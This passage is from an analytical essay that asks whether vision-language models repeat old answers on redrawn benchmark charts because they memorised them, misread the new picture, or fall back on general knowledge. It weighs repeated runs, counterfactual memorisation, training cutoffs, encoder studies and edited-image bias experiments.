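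Whenever researchers select questions by a single success, they should expect some decline on the next attempt, even though a real model's questions don't fall neatly into ones it can answer and ones it guesses. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) reports that most questions on which language models had high accuracy at first had lower accuracy at the second measurement, although this effect did not explain all the changes.

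### Repeating the runs

Requiring a model to succeed several times would remove most lucky answers. Jiang and colleagues did something like this for the five GPT models on ChartMuseum, running each original chart and its ten variants two more times.

They counted a failure whenever a model had answered the original chart correctly in the first run but got at least one of the ten variants wrong. There were 321 such failures. A failure counted as recurring if the model got the original right in all three runs and got at least one variant wrong in each of them. By this test, 216 of the failures recurred, or 67%:

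| Model | Failures in the first run | Recurred | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47 | 25 | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 67 | 42 | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 61 | 40 | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65 | 47 | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81 | 62 | 77% |

The overall scores varied less between runs than the individual failures did. Over the three runs, GPT-5.4 averaged 69.0% on the original charts (standard deviation 1.4 points) and 55.8% on the variants (standard deviation 0.6 points). All five models scored lower on the variants than on the originals in every run.

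Luck is also unlikely to explain most of the 216 cases, because they recurred. A model that guesses among four options and is right once has a 1 in 16 chance of being right on both of the next two attempts. The other 105 failures did not meet the test because in a later run the model got either the original wrong or all ten variants right.

However, the test is easy to meet on the variants, since one error in ten is enough and it can be on a different variant each time. If a model gets each variant right 90% of the time and its errors fall at random, it will miss at least one of the ten in 65% of runs, and in both repeat runs 42% of the time. At 80% accuracy per variant, the chance of at least one miss in both runs rises to 80%. Some of the recurring failures may therefore be unrelated errors.

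The test also treats stale and noisy answers alike. Jiang and colleagues do not report how many stale predictions were stale again in the later runs, which is the figure most relevant to memorisation. If most disappeared, they would look like coincidences, but if they recurred on the same variants, something would be steering the model towards the old answer.

A model that repeats a wrong answer more often than chance would predict could still be misreading the picture in a consistent way. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested models on tangled paths, where the answer was a sequence of eight colours. When two runs of the same model both failed on a picture, they gave exactly the same wrong sequence in 42% to 74% of cases, depending on the model (46.5% for GPT-5.4). With so many possible sequences, chance would almost never produce such a match. Memorised benchmark answers are also an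 unlikely cause, since the repeated sequences were wrong for the pictures shown.

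## The argument from a repeated answer to memorisation

Jiang and colleagues call their stale predictions consistent with possible memorisation. They add that their results cannot separate it from random variation, harder variants, misread pictures or other faults in reasoning. For item memorisation to explain a repeated answer, all of the following have to be true:

1. Exposure: the model met the chart, or the question with its answer, in training.
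2. Retention: the model still had the answer when training ended.
3. Recall: the redrawn chart and its question bring that answer back.
4. Override: the recalled answer wins over what the redrawn chart shows.
5. No equal rival: nothing else explains the repetition as well.

If memorisation explains a model's answer of "New York" on the redrawn rent chart, the model must have learned that answer from the original item, recalled it, and given it even though San Diego's blue bar now covers nearly all the orange.

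Recall is the easiest of these to accept, because a variant keeps the original's design and almost always its exact question. Exposure and retention are facts about training that a model's answers don't directly reveal. In override, the model might ignore the chart altogether, or it might try to read the chart and give the remembered answer only when it is unsure. In the second case, memorised answers will appear mostly on hard charts, and a model that reads charts well could have memorised many answers without showing it.

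A stale prediction is also stronger evidence of memorisation when memorised items are more common. Suppose a model repeats its old answer on 80% of the variants of memorised items and, through chance or misreading, on 5% of the variants of other items. If it has memorised one item in ten, 64% of its stale predictions come from memorised items, but if it has memorised one in a hundred, only 14% do.

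### Training with and without the item

A strict definition of memorisation compares models that trained on an item with models that did not. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, write it as

$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\left[M(A(S), x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\left[M(A(S), x)\right]$$

Here *x* is a training item, *S* is a random subset of the training data, *A*(*S*) is the model trained on *S*, and *M* measures how well that model does on *x*. The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over many subsets and training runs. The left-hand average covers models trained with *x*, and the right-hand one covers models trained without it.

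The subtraction removes the effect of general knowledge. If most models would answer "New York" to the rent question without having seen the chart, both averages are high and the difference is small. A model can therefore have the item in its training data, answer it correctly from training, and still not have memorised it in this sense.

A single finished model cannot show the difference, because it belongs to only one of the two groups. Even a matched pair of models would not be enough, because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, training is random enough to hide the effect of one item. For each of three text collections, they trained 400 small language models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents, so roughly 100 models were trained on any given document and the other 300 were not. Nobody will train hundreds of copies of GPT-5.4 to repeat this. *A Prior-Aware Metric for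 Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) proposes a measure that needs less computation, but the paper still gives this comparison as the definition of memorisation. Researchers can also approximate the comparison by deliberately training a model on benchmark items.

Documents with more near-duplicates had lower memorisation scores (a correlation of −0.39), because models that missed one copy usually saw another. When dozens of websites repost a chart, the comparison would be meaningful only if the second group of models had seen none of the copies.

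The same team also defined the influence of one item on another, which fits stale predictions better. It uses the same subtraction, but measures the models on a second item *x′*:

$$\mathrm{infl}(x \Rightarrow x') = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\left[M(A(S), x')\right] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\left[M(A(S), x')\right]$$

Let *x* be the original chart with its question and answer, let *x′* be a variant, and let *M* equal 1 when a model gives the old answer to *x′*. The influence is how much training on *x* raises the probability of this stale prediction. If 30% of models that saw the rent item answer "New York" on the redrawn chart, and 25% of the other models do, memorisation accounts for 5 of the 30 points and something else accounts for 25.

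In the text experiments, influence fell quickly as documents became less similar. One news article had an influence of 0.378 on an identical copy. Another had an influence of 0.121 on a nearly identical report from a different website, and a third had 0.036 on a differently worded report of the same event. A redrawn chart is hard to place on this scale because it has the same question as the original and a similar picture, but different data.

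### The same inference in text

Researchers inferred memorisation from repeated answers in text tasks before anyone did so with charts. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, gave models a question and a passage containing the answer, then replaced the answer throughout the passage with another name. In one example, the question is whom the United States fought in the First World War, and in the altered passage the country declares war on Taiwan. A model that answers "Germany" has drawn on its training rather than the passage.

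As in Chartographer, the team counted only questions that the model had answered correctly before the change. They summarised the results as a memorisation ratio:

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of altered examples on which the model gives the original answer, and $p_s$ is the share on which it gives the substitute. On charts, these correspond to stale predictions and correct updates. The ratio leaves out a third category, "other", which corresponds to noisy updates. On ChartMuseum, the ratio is 12.6% for GPT-5.4, 23% for GPT-4o and 44% for LLaVA-OneVision. These figures are a little low, because correct updates include variants whose answer did not change.

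For text, the researchers knew what the models had trained on because they trained T5, a language model, on a public collection called Natural Questions. The ratio was 29.5% on questions from the training set and 1.5% on new questions whose answers did not appear there. This is good evidence that repetition can depend on training.

But the ratio was also 27.1% on new questions whose answers appeared in the training set. Some of these questions resembled ones the model had trained on, so memory of similar items may explain part of this. Even so, the model went back to its old answer almost as often on new questions as on ones it had trained on. Having seen the answer in training seems to be enough to produce this behaviour, even when the model has not trained on the question.

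Longpre and colleagues use "memorised" for anything a model learned in training, including the fact that the United States fought Germany. The strict definition excludes such facts, because a model would still know them if any one document were removed from its training data. When people borrow the word from this research to discuss charts, they can easily mistake evidence that the model used something it had learned for evidence that it had seen the test item.

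A low ratio does not rule out memorisation either. When the team added altered passages to the training data, the ratio on the training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. The model had still trained on those questions, but it had learned to rely on the passage and rarely overrode it. Similarly, *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports ratios below 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on another collection for models that were also exposed to the questions in training, with several passages for each.

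*Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) adds that the ratio can be low because a model never knew the original answer. The paper also calculates the ratio for individual questions by changing only the passage, and the ten variants of each chart question allow the same calculation. For the proprietary models, the ratio is 56% on the CharXiv question about paired bars, where the old answer was "biotic resources", and 10% on the staircase question. If memorised answers cause any of the stale predictions, questions like the first are the ones to check.

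### Rationales that reuse old claims

The best evidence for memorisation in the Chartographer results comes from the models' rationales. If a model is recalling the original chart, its rationale for the variant might describe the original. Jiang and colleagues tested this on ChartMuseum with three of the proprietary models. For each model, they took all the stale predictions and an equal-sized random sample of noisy updates, then compared the model's rationale for each variant with its rationale for the original chart.

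GPT-4.1 mini scored each pair from 0 to 100 on three scales: how much the variant's rationale reused specific claims about the chart, how similar the two rationales were in meaning, and whether they followed the same strategy. It received the question and both rationales, but not the final answers or whether they were correct. ROUGE-L measured word overlap from 0 to 1, based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Each cell below gives the figure for stale predictions first, then the figure for noisy updates.

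| Model | Pairs of each kind | Claim reuse | Meaning | Strategy | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 91 | 89.1 / 59.2 | 89.1 / 57.8 | 93.1 / 80.5 | 0.512 / 0.407 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65 | 86.8 / 57.8 | 84.9 / 57.7 | 88.8 / 72.2 | 0.465 / 0.400 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 85.6 / 65.7 | 86.8 / 62.9 | 90.2 / 80.2 | 0.454 / 0.389 |

The gap in claim reuse is large, between 20 and 30 points, and it appears in models from three developers. But a stale prediction has the same answer as the original by definition, and a noisy update has a different one. Any rationale that leads to "New York" has to claim that New Yorkers spend the largest share of their income on rent, so two such rationales will share a claim that a rationale for "Boston" can't make. The gap would therefore appear even if the model had never seen the chart in training and had misread the variant.

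Hiding the final answers from the judge doesn't solve this, because the rationales usually name the answer. The gap is also much smaller for strategy, which depends less on the answer, than for claims and meaning. We would expect this if the shared answer accounted for much of the gap.

A better comparison group would be the variants where the correct answer stayed the same and the model repeated it. In these cases too, the two rationales support the same answer with different data. If stale predictions scored no higher than these correct repeats, the shared answer could explain the whole gap. Jiang and colleagues already have the model's answers for this group, since they counted such cases as correct updates. A stricter comparison would count only claims that are true of the original chart, false of the variant, and not needed to support the answer.

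It is also unclear where a model would have memorised a rationale from. The published ChartMuseum items contain an image, a question, a short answer, a reasoning type and the source website, but no explanation. Training on an item could teach a model the answer "New York", but not an argument for it. However, Tang and colleagues also published Claude 3.7 Sonnet's full outputs on the development questions, the set that Chartographer draws on, so worked answers to these questions may have been online. Unless a model was trained on those outputs, similar wording more likely comes from its tendency to write similar explanations for similar prompts.

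### The "Watching TV" chart

Jiang and colleagues look most closely at a ChartMuseum question that asks which time-wasting activity lasts longest. The chart shows activities as irregular bands along an age axis, with time wasters in red. The correct answer for the original chart is "Watching TV". In the variant, another activity lasts longest, but GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all answered "Watching TV" again. The team chose this question for its high stale rate, so it is not typical.

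GPT-5.4's two rationales are almost identical. According to both, watching TV "stretches across the widest age range", starts in early childhood and lasts longer than video games or going to concerts. The only substantive difference is that watching TV continues "into adulthood" in the original and "into early adulthood" in the variant. Of all the results, this looks most like a model reciting an old answer. However, neither rationale gives any ages, so we can't tell whether GPT-5.4 measured the bands badly or didn't measure them at all.

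The other two models gave ages, and these changed:

| Model | Chart | Watching TV | Video games | Going to concerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Original | 1–2 to 32 | from 8–9, tapering off | not mentioned |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Variant | 3–4 to 32 | from 8–9 | 17–18 to 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Original | 6 to past 32 | not mentioned | from 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Variant | 4 to 32 | 7 to 21 | 17 to 31 |

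Claude placed the start of the TV band later on the variant than on the original, and Gemini placed it earlier, which reduced the gap between their answers from about four years to almost nothing. Each model also listed a red activity that it had left out before. Memorisation of the original chart would not explain these changes, which suggests that both models took at least some of their figures from the new picture.

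The mistake then looks like a misreading. Gemini's figures for the variant are 28 years for watching TV and 14 years for each of the other two activities, so its answer, "Watching TV", follows from them. Since that answer is wrong, at least one of the figures must be far off.

Fresh figures do not rule out memorisation, though. A model's written reasoning may not reflect what determined its answer, and a model that favours "Watching TV" from memory could produce ages that support it. The ages may also have changed at random. Running each model several times on the original chart would show how much they vary when the data stay the same. If Claude sometimes gave 3 or 4 as the starting age for the TV band on the original, the shift on the variant would be weak evidence that it had read the new data.

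Jiang and colleagues describe the case as consistent with memorisation of the chart or its answer, but do not rule out a visual error. The ages that Claude and Gemini gave are more naturally explained by a visual error, while GPT-5.4's answer could have either cause.

### Which models could have seen the questions

A benchmark's release date helps show which models could have seen its questions and answers during training. If memorising them caused most stale predictions, models trained before the benchmark existed should make few such predictions on it. ChartMuseum came out in May 2025 with new questions.

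GPT-4o had the highest stale rate of the proprietary models on ChartMuseum. Its pre-training data end in October 2023, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). LLaVA-OneVision had the highest rate of the open-source models. Li, Zhang and colleagues gathered its training data between January and June 2024 (*LLaVA-OneVision*, 2024). Both models predate the questions by about a year or more.

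The same check is possible for most of the other models. For each model, the table lists the date its training data ends if a source gives it, and otherwise the date the developer released or described the model. The GPT-4.1 date is from *Agents of Discovery* (2025), and the GPT-5.4 date is from OpenAI's *GPT-5.4* page. The stale rates and shares are for ChartMuseum.

| Model | Date | Predates ChartMuseum | Stale rate | Stale share of errors |
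|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | Yes | 13.5% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 | June 2024 | Yes | 12.8% | 27% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | June 2024 | Yes | 27.0% | 41% |
| Pixtral-12B | 2024 (release) | Yes | 12.9% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | February 2025 (release) | Yes | 15.4% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | April 2025 (release) | Yes | 6.1% | 15% |
| InternVL3-8B | April 2025 (release) | Yes | 18.2% | 28% |
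| Claude Haiku 4.5 | July 2025 | No | 7.3% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | No | 9.1% | 25% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | November 2025 (release) | No | 9.4% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | January 2026 | No | 6.6% | 19% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 2026 (release) | No | 11.7% | 23% |

On average, 26% of the errors made by models that predate ChartMuseum were stale, compared with 20% for the later models. If memorisation explained stale errors, the later models should have had the higher share, because only they could have trained on the published questions. The difference is small, and it shrinks to three points without LLaVA-OneVision.

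The training cutoff dates are not exact. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's *Models overview* lists August 2025 as the limit of reliable knowledge and January 2026 as the end of the training data, while *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025. *LLMLagBench* (2025) tested OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on dated events and found that its reliable knowledge stopped in September 2023, ten months before OpenAI's stated cutoff. A model may therefore have learned little from the last months before its stated cutoff, which makes exposure less certain for the later models in the table.

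An error in the other direction would matter more for GPT-4o, because OpenAI's date covers pre-training and later training could have used newer data. LLaVA-OneVision is a cleaner case because its developers published the finished model in 2024, and Jiang's team ran a downloaded copy. LLaVA-OneVision also has the highest stale share in the table.

### Two replies

A defender of the memorisation account can point out that the charts are older than the questions. Tang and colleagues collected them from websites, where some had presumably been online for years, so GPT-4o may have learned an answer from a chart or the article around it without ever seeing the question. This would still count as item memorisation, but it would be harder than remembering a short answer to a question.

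The reply also can't apply to every chart. The metals-price line in ChartMuseum peaks in May 2024, so the chart cannot have been in data that end in October 2023. CharXiv allows a wider test because all its charts come from preprints posted by September 2023, just before GPT-4o's cutoff. If older source charts explained GPT-4o's stale predictions, those predictions should make up a larger share of its errors on CharXiv than on ChartMuseum, which includes newer charts. The shares were 21% on CharXiv and 24% on ChartMuseum.

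The other reply is that ChartQA produced by far the fewest stale predictions, although it is the oldest of the three benchmarks and the one most likely to be in training data. LLaVA-OneVision's stale rate was 3.9% on ChartQA and 27.0% on ChartMuseum, even though its training data included 18,300 ChartQA samples. Those samples probably came from the official training set, not from the charts that Jiang's team used. The defender can say that ChartQA is easier, and that a model that can read the new numbers off the bars doesn't have to rely on a remembered answer, even if it has one.

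This explains why there are few errors on ChartQA, but not why so few of them are repeats. If models had memorised many ChartQA answers and fell back on them whenever they failed to read a chart, a large share of their errors should be stale. For the proprietary models, 7% of errors on ChartQA were stale, against 22% on the other two benchmarks. The share may be lower on ChartQA because more of its answers are free numbers, which models rarely repeat by chance, but a model could repeat a memorised number as easily as a memorised name.

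InternVL3-8B is an exception, because a larger share of its errors were stale on ChartQA (37%) than on ChartMuseum. That is about 51 stale predictions. Each question has ten variants, so as few as six questions could account for all of them. Anyone looking for memorised ChartQA answers might start with the questions that produced them.

### Weaker and stronger models

Weaker models had higher stale rates, mostly because they made more errors of every kind. If memorisation were the cause, larger models should repeat stale answers more often. Bordt and colleagues found that larger language models retained more of the benchmark questions planted in their training text. In the text experiments by Longpre and colleagues, the memorisation ratio on familiar questions rose from under 15% for the smallest T5 to at least 50% for the largest, with 11 billion parameters.

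Chartographer includes four pairs of models from the same family that differ in size or price, and their stale shares show no consistent pattern. GPT-4.1 had a higher share than GPT-4.1 mini on ChartMuseum (27% against 15%) but a lower one on CharXiv (21% against 29%). GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini were level on ChartMuseum at 25%, but the smaller model had the higher share on CharXiv (32% against 20%). Claude Sonnet 4.6 was about four percentage points above Claude Haiku 4.5 on both benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro was five points above Gemini 2.5 Flash on CharXiv and one point below it on ChartMuseum.

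A larger model may memorise more answers but rely on them less because it reads charts better, so the two effects could cancel out. The lack of a pattern would then be consistent with memorisation, but comparing stale rates between models would be a poor way to judge how much each one memorised.

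## Failure to see that the chart has changed

A model that has memorised nothing can still repeat its old answer if it fails to take in the new data. On the redrawn rent chart, San Diego's blue bar covers nearly all the orange, and a model can miss this in three ways:

- Encoder confusion: the visual encoder turns the two charts into nearly the same numbers, so the language model has almost nothing to tell them apart by.
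- Unused detail: the encoder's numbers reflect the longer blue bar, but the language model answers without using them.
- Misreading: the model uses the bar but gets its length wrong, for example by reading San Diego's rent as $2,500 instead of $3,500.

These failures should produce different errors. Encoder confusion leads to the same answer on both charts, apart from random variation, so it shows up as stale predictions. A misreading can lead to any wrong answer and matches the old one only by chance. Roughly three quarters of the wrong answers on the CharXiv and ChartMuseum variants were new, so encoder confusion is unlikely to be the usual problem, though it could still explain many of the stale predictions.

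### Image pairs that encoders confuse

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence of encoder confusion. It studied CLIP, the visual encoder in most open vision-language models at the time. CLIP learned by matching images to their captions, which teaches it what a picture is about but not necessarily the position or number of objects in it.

The team searched for pairs of images that have almost identical embeddings in CLIP (cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 is the maximum) but very different ones in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone (below 0.6). They wrote simple questions for 150 such pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right, and a model had to answer correctly for both images to get credit for the pair. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Guessing would get 25% of the pairs right, and every model except GPT-4V and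 Gemini scored below that. A model that gives the same answer for both images always fails the pair, so these low scores suggest that models often did this.

The models also tended to fail on the same kinds of detail as CLIP. Across nine kinds, including orientation and counting, the correlation with CLIP was above 0.7 for two models that use it as their encoder.

Two charts can have similar codes even when the encoder has kept the detail that distinguishes them. In *On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP on FigureQA, a collection of yes/no questions about charts. CLIP chose the true caption over a false one 48.6% of the time, no better than guessing. A vision-language model that used CLIP scored 51.2% on the questions. The team then trained the model on 250,000 chart examples without changing the encoder, and its score rose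 to 78.4%. The encoder's output must therefore have contained much of the detail, in a form the caption test could not detect. With an encoder retrained on charts, the score reached 86.2%, so the original encoder had either lost some detail or made it harder to extract.

The language model can also make up for a weak encoder. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) weakened the visual representations in three CLIP-based models and found that the language model recovered most of the lost performance.

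Some newer models still confuse similar pictures. When *AMVICC* (2026) gave the pairs from Tong's team to 11 later models, most still did badly on position and counting. Wan, Zheng and Chang (2026), in *VDiff-Bench*, showed models two similar images together and asked which of four statements described a difference between them. One of the four was always that there was no difference, and it was always false. Accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 89.6% across 11 models, three of which Jiang and colleagues had also tested:

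| Model | Differences identified | Chose "no difference" | Stale rate on ChartMuseum | Stale share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84.4% | 5.2% | 9.1% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 12.1% | 9.8% | 26% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 35.8% | 43.1% | 27.0% | 41% |

LLaVA-OneVision missed differences most often and had the highest stale share of all 15 models in Chartographer. Since it predates ChartMuseum's questions, failure to see the changes is a better explanation for its stale predictions than memorised answers. But Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 have almost equal stale shares, even though Gemini 2.5 Flash chose "no difference" more than twice as often. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and many of the test's changes, such as added noise or smoother skin, have no counterpart in Chartographer.

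Low resolution does not seem to be the main obstacle on charts. When Jiang and colleagues halved the width and height of the ChartMuseum reconstructions and tested five GPT models on them, average accuracy fell only from 53.5% to 51.1%.

### Detail that is present but unused

Researchers can check whether a detail has reached a model's internal states by training a probe, a simple formula that predicts a known quantity from those states. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) trained probes to recover the coordinates of points in a plot at every layer, or processing step, of the encoder and the language model. If probes fail in the encoder, the model never recorded the positions. If they succeed there but the model still answers wrongly, the error arises after the encoder.

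Several such studies have found the detail intact. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, showed that vision-language models do far worse on visual tasks than their own encoders. Probes at every layer were about as accurate as the encoder alone, yet the models' answers resembled those they gave without a picture. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) found that probes could read the true number of objects from a model's internal states when the model gave a wrong one. That study used artificial pictures with one to nine objects, but the same thing could happen on CharXiv's staircase question, where models had to count steps.

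One explanation is that models rely on details they can put into words. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) marked a shape in one picture and asked models to find it among four shapes in another. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 99.7% of the time for common shapes such as stars, but 57.1% for random squiggles. Comparing the model's internal codes for the squiggles directly gave the right match 86.1% of the time. When asked to reason step by step, the model matched only 37.7% of squiggles correctly, apparently because it made up descriptions that led to wrong matches.

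This may matter for Chartographer, whose prompt asks for a rationale before the answer. A model can easily write a city name or a printed number in a rationale, but the length of an irregular band, as in the "Watching TV" chart, is hard to put into words. Shahgir and colleagues found that models trained directly on the matching task learned to compare the shapes, so the weakness isn't built into the models' design.

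On simple bar charts, even small changes can affect a model's answer. Niu, Zhu and Che (2026), in *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, made pairs of charts in which one bar differed in height by a single axis tick. They copied internal states from a model's run on one chart into its run on the other and measured how far this restored the first chart's answer. States from the area where the height had changed had more effect than those from the unchanged part of the bar. One of their two models was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which Chartographer also covers. Encoder confusion is therefore unlikely to explain that model's failures on plain bar charts, though many of ChartMuseum's designs are more complicated.

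All of this evidence comes from open models, mostly small ones, because probing requires access to a model's internal states. A successful probe also shows only that a detail is available, and the language model may still be unable to use it in practice.

### Detail that a model reads wrongly

Models often misread charts. *Do MLLMs See What We See?* (2026) describes models that read a value as 40 when it lined up with 50 on the axis, picked the bar next to the right one, or matched a colour to the wrong interval in the legend. Sometimes the model's explanation never mentions the wrong value, and readers can only infer it from the conclusion.

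High benchmark scores can hide such errors. *Plot Twist* (Razeghi, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) tested models on basic questions about axis ranges and values in real charts. Gemini Pro Vision got 57.9% right, and other popular models did about as well or worse.

*ChartAB* (Bansal, Soselia and colleagues, 2025) gave models pairs of charts that differed in one to three data values. The models were much better at finding the differences when they first copied out the data from each chart, then compared the lists. Chartographer's variants require the same kind of careful reading, but its prompt asks only for a brief rationale.

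A model that misreads the changed chart is most likely to give the old answer when that answer is still nearly right. If San Diego's rent rises just enough to put it ahead of New York, a small error in reading either bar is enough to make New York the answer again. If New York's rent falls by half, the model would have to make a much larger error to give the old answer.

### Results by type of question

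ChartMuseum labels each question by where its answer lies. The table gives average accuracy on the variants, counting only questions that a model had answered correctly on the original chart.

| Basis of the answer | Proprietary models | Open-source models |
|---|---|---|
| Printed text | 78.7% | 48.2% |
| Either text or visual marks | 62.0% | 46.4% |
| Text and visual marks together | 53.2% | 41.3% |
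| Visual marks | 46.0% | 33.1% |

The gap is widest for some of the strongest models. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 95.2% of the variants right when the answer depended on text and 46.8% when it depended on visual marks. LLaVA-OneVision is the exception, with 30.0% on text and 31.0% on visual marks.

One of the text questions uses a chart with party names and seat numbers printed on it. The correct answer changes from 47 in the original to 72 in a variant, and all the model answers that Jiang and colleagues show for that variant are 72. A model could memorise "47" as easily as "Watching TV". If most failures came from models repeating memorised answers regardless of what the chart showed, models should do about as badly on text questions as on visual ones. Instead, the failures are concentrated where the chart is hard to read, which favours a visual explanation.

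But if a model falls back on memory only when it is unsure of the chart, it would use the printed seat numbers over a remembered "47" but might still answer "Watching TV" from memory when the chart shows irregular bands. Accuracy would then be lower on visual questions than on text questions even if the model had memorised both answers equally well. These accuracies also do not distinguish stale predictions from noisy updates, and Jiang and colleagues do not give stale rates for each type of question.

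A visual explanation also has to account for the models' higher scores on the original charts. Proprietary models averaged 56.7% on all the original ChartMuseum questions, 57.1% on the reconstructions and 44.7% on the variants. If poor chart reading were the only cause of errors, all three scores should be equally low. Memorised answers could explain the difference, because they are still correct on a reconstruction but usually wrong on a variant.

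The original data may also be easier to read. ChartMuseum's question writers tended to ask about a chart's main message, which a published chart usually makes obvious. Generated data might not make any one city or activity stand out, so a quick look would give the right answer more often on the original than on the variants. The same models showed no such drop on CharXiv, where they averaged 59.2% on the originals and 61.6% on the variants.

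### Two CharXiv questions

The CharXiv question about paired bars shows how a quick look can produce a stale prediction. Each panel of the figure contains pairs of bars, with one bar in each pair marked (A). The task is to name the panel in which every unmarked bar is smaller than its (A) partner. The answer is "biotic resources" in the original and "abiotic resources" in one variant. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that variant correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated "biotic resources". Across all proprietary models and variants, 48% of outcomes were stale predictions.

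A single reversed pair is enough to rule out a panel. Suppose the biotic panel has six pairs and the new data reverse one of them. The other five still fit the description and the panel looks much the same, so a model that goes by the general pattern instead of checking every pair will miss the exception and choose this panel both before and after the change. A model could also find the right panel but give the wrong name, since the two names differ by only one letter.

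Another CharXiv question uses panels of economic curves and asks which panel moves most strongly in the opposite direction to inflation over a short interval. The correct answer is "real rate" in the original and "nominal rate" in one variant. On that variant, GPT-5.4 answered "taxes", Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "debt to GDP" and GPT-5.4 mini answered "output". Overall, 47% of the outcomes were correct updates, 53% were noisy updates and none were stale.

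These answers show that there were at least five panels. If there were exactly five, and the models had chosen at random among the wrong ones, up to a quarter of their errors would have been stale. The share should have been even higher if they had memorised "real rate" and fell back on it whenever they could not read the chart. The models failed on more than half the variants but never gave the old answer.

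Both questions come from the public part of CharXiv, so the models had a similar opportunity to train on them. The charts' appearance explains the difference more easily. The bars can keep their general pattern when the answer changes, but once the curves move, the figure's overall look no longer suggests the old panel. This explanation is not conclusive, because a model can retain one benchmark item and forget another. The three CharXiv questions on which Jiang and colleagues found mostly stale errors also each involved a different kind of visual task, so no single visual weakness accounts for them.

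### When a chart's look brings back an answer

A model's failure to see the new data explains why it missed the new answer, but not why it gave the old one, which it may have memorised. Visual failure and memorisation can therefore both contribute to the same stale prediction.

The overall look of a chart could trigger recall, though probably less strongly than words. In *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues found that models recalled about half as many facts when they had to identify something from its picture instead of its name. But a variant shares the original chart's design and wording, so it supplies both kinds of trigger.

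Shallow visual matching means answering from a chart's overall look without reading the details that decide the question. A model may match the redrawn figure to a chart stored from training and produce the answer stored with it, "biotic resources", which is item memorisation triggered by the chart's look. Or the model may have no stored chart and answer "biotic resources" because it reads the new figure coarsely and finds that most of the bars in the biotic panel fit the description.

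A model that recalls a memorised answer and one that reads the chart only coarsely give the same answer on a lightly edited chart. Both rely only on the question and the chart's overall look, which a light edit doesn't change. Repeated runs and rationales may not distinguish the two either, since a coarse reading can also recur across runs and produce similar descriptions of similar charts.

The same ambiguity arises with optical illusions. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) altered classic illusions so that the usual answer became wrong, and many models still gave it. The paper lists both poorly separated visual representations and language priors among the likely causes.

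A coarse reading of the chart and recall from memory should lead to different answers when the edit is heavy. If the new data reversed every pair of bars in the biotic panel, a coarse reading would no longer support "biotic resources", but a model could still recall that answer from the colours, the labels and the question. Chartographer's published stale rates do not separate light edits from heavy ones.

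## General knowledge and habitual answers

A model can learn an answer in training without learning it from the benchmark. New York's rents are famously high, so a model that has read many news stories about them can answer "New York" to the rent question without having seen the chart or the question before. If it gives that answer again when the redrawn chart shows San Diego ahead, this is a stale prediction. The answer alone looks the same as one caused by a memorised item.

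Under the strict definition, an answer from general knowledge is not memorised, because the model would give it even without the rent item in its training data.

### Five-legged pumas

The clearest evidence that general knowledge can override a picture comes from edited images of familiar things. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) gave a puma a fifth leg and an Adidas logo a fourth stripe, and made similar edits to other subjects. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, mostly with counting questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" On unedited pictures, all five models recognised the subjects and gave the right numbers every time.

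The table shows the averages for the five models after the edits. The last column gives what the team calls the bias rate, the share of answers that match the familiar fact.

| Subject | Change | Correct | Familiar answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.1% | 94.1% |
| Brand logos | Altered stripes, circles or other features | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| National flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 9.3% | 88.9% |
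| Chess pieces | One piece missing or replaced | 26.3% | 67.9% |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| Optical illusions | Half altered to reverse the answer | 50.9% | 49.1% |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.4% | 43.5% |
| Average | | 17.05% | 75.70% |

The overall accuracy of 17.05% is slightly inflated by the illusions, which came with yes/no questions and half of which were unaltered. Without the illusions, the average is 11.4%. About nine in ten of all wrong answers were the familiar ones.

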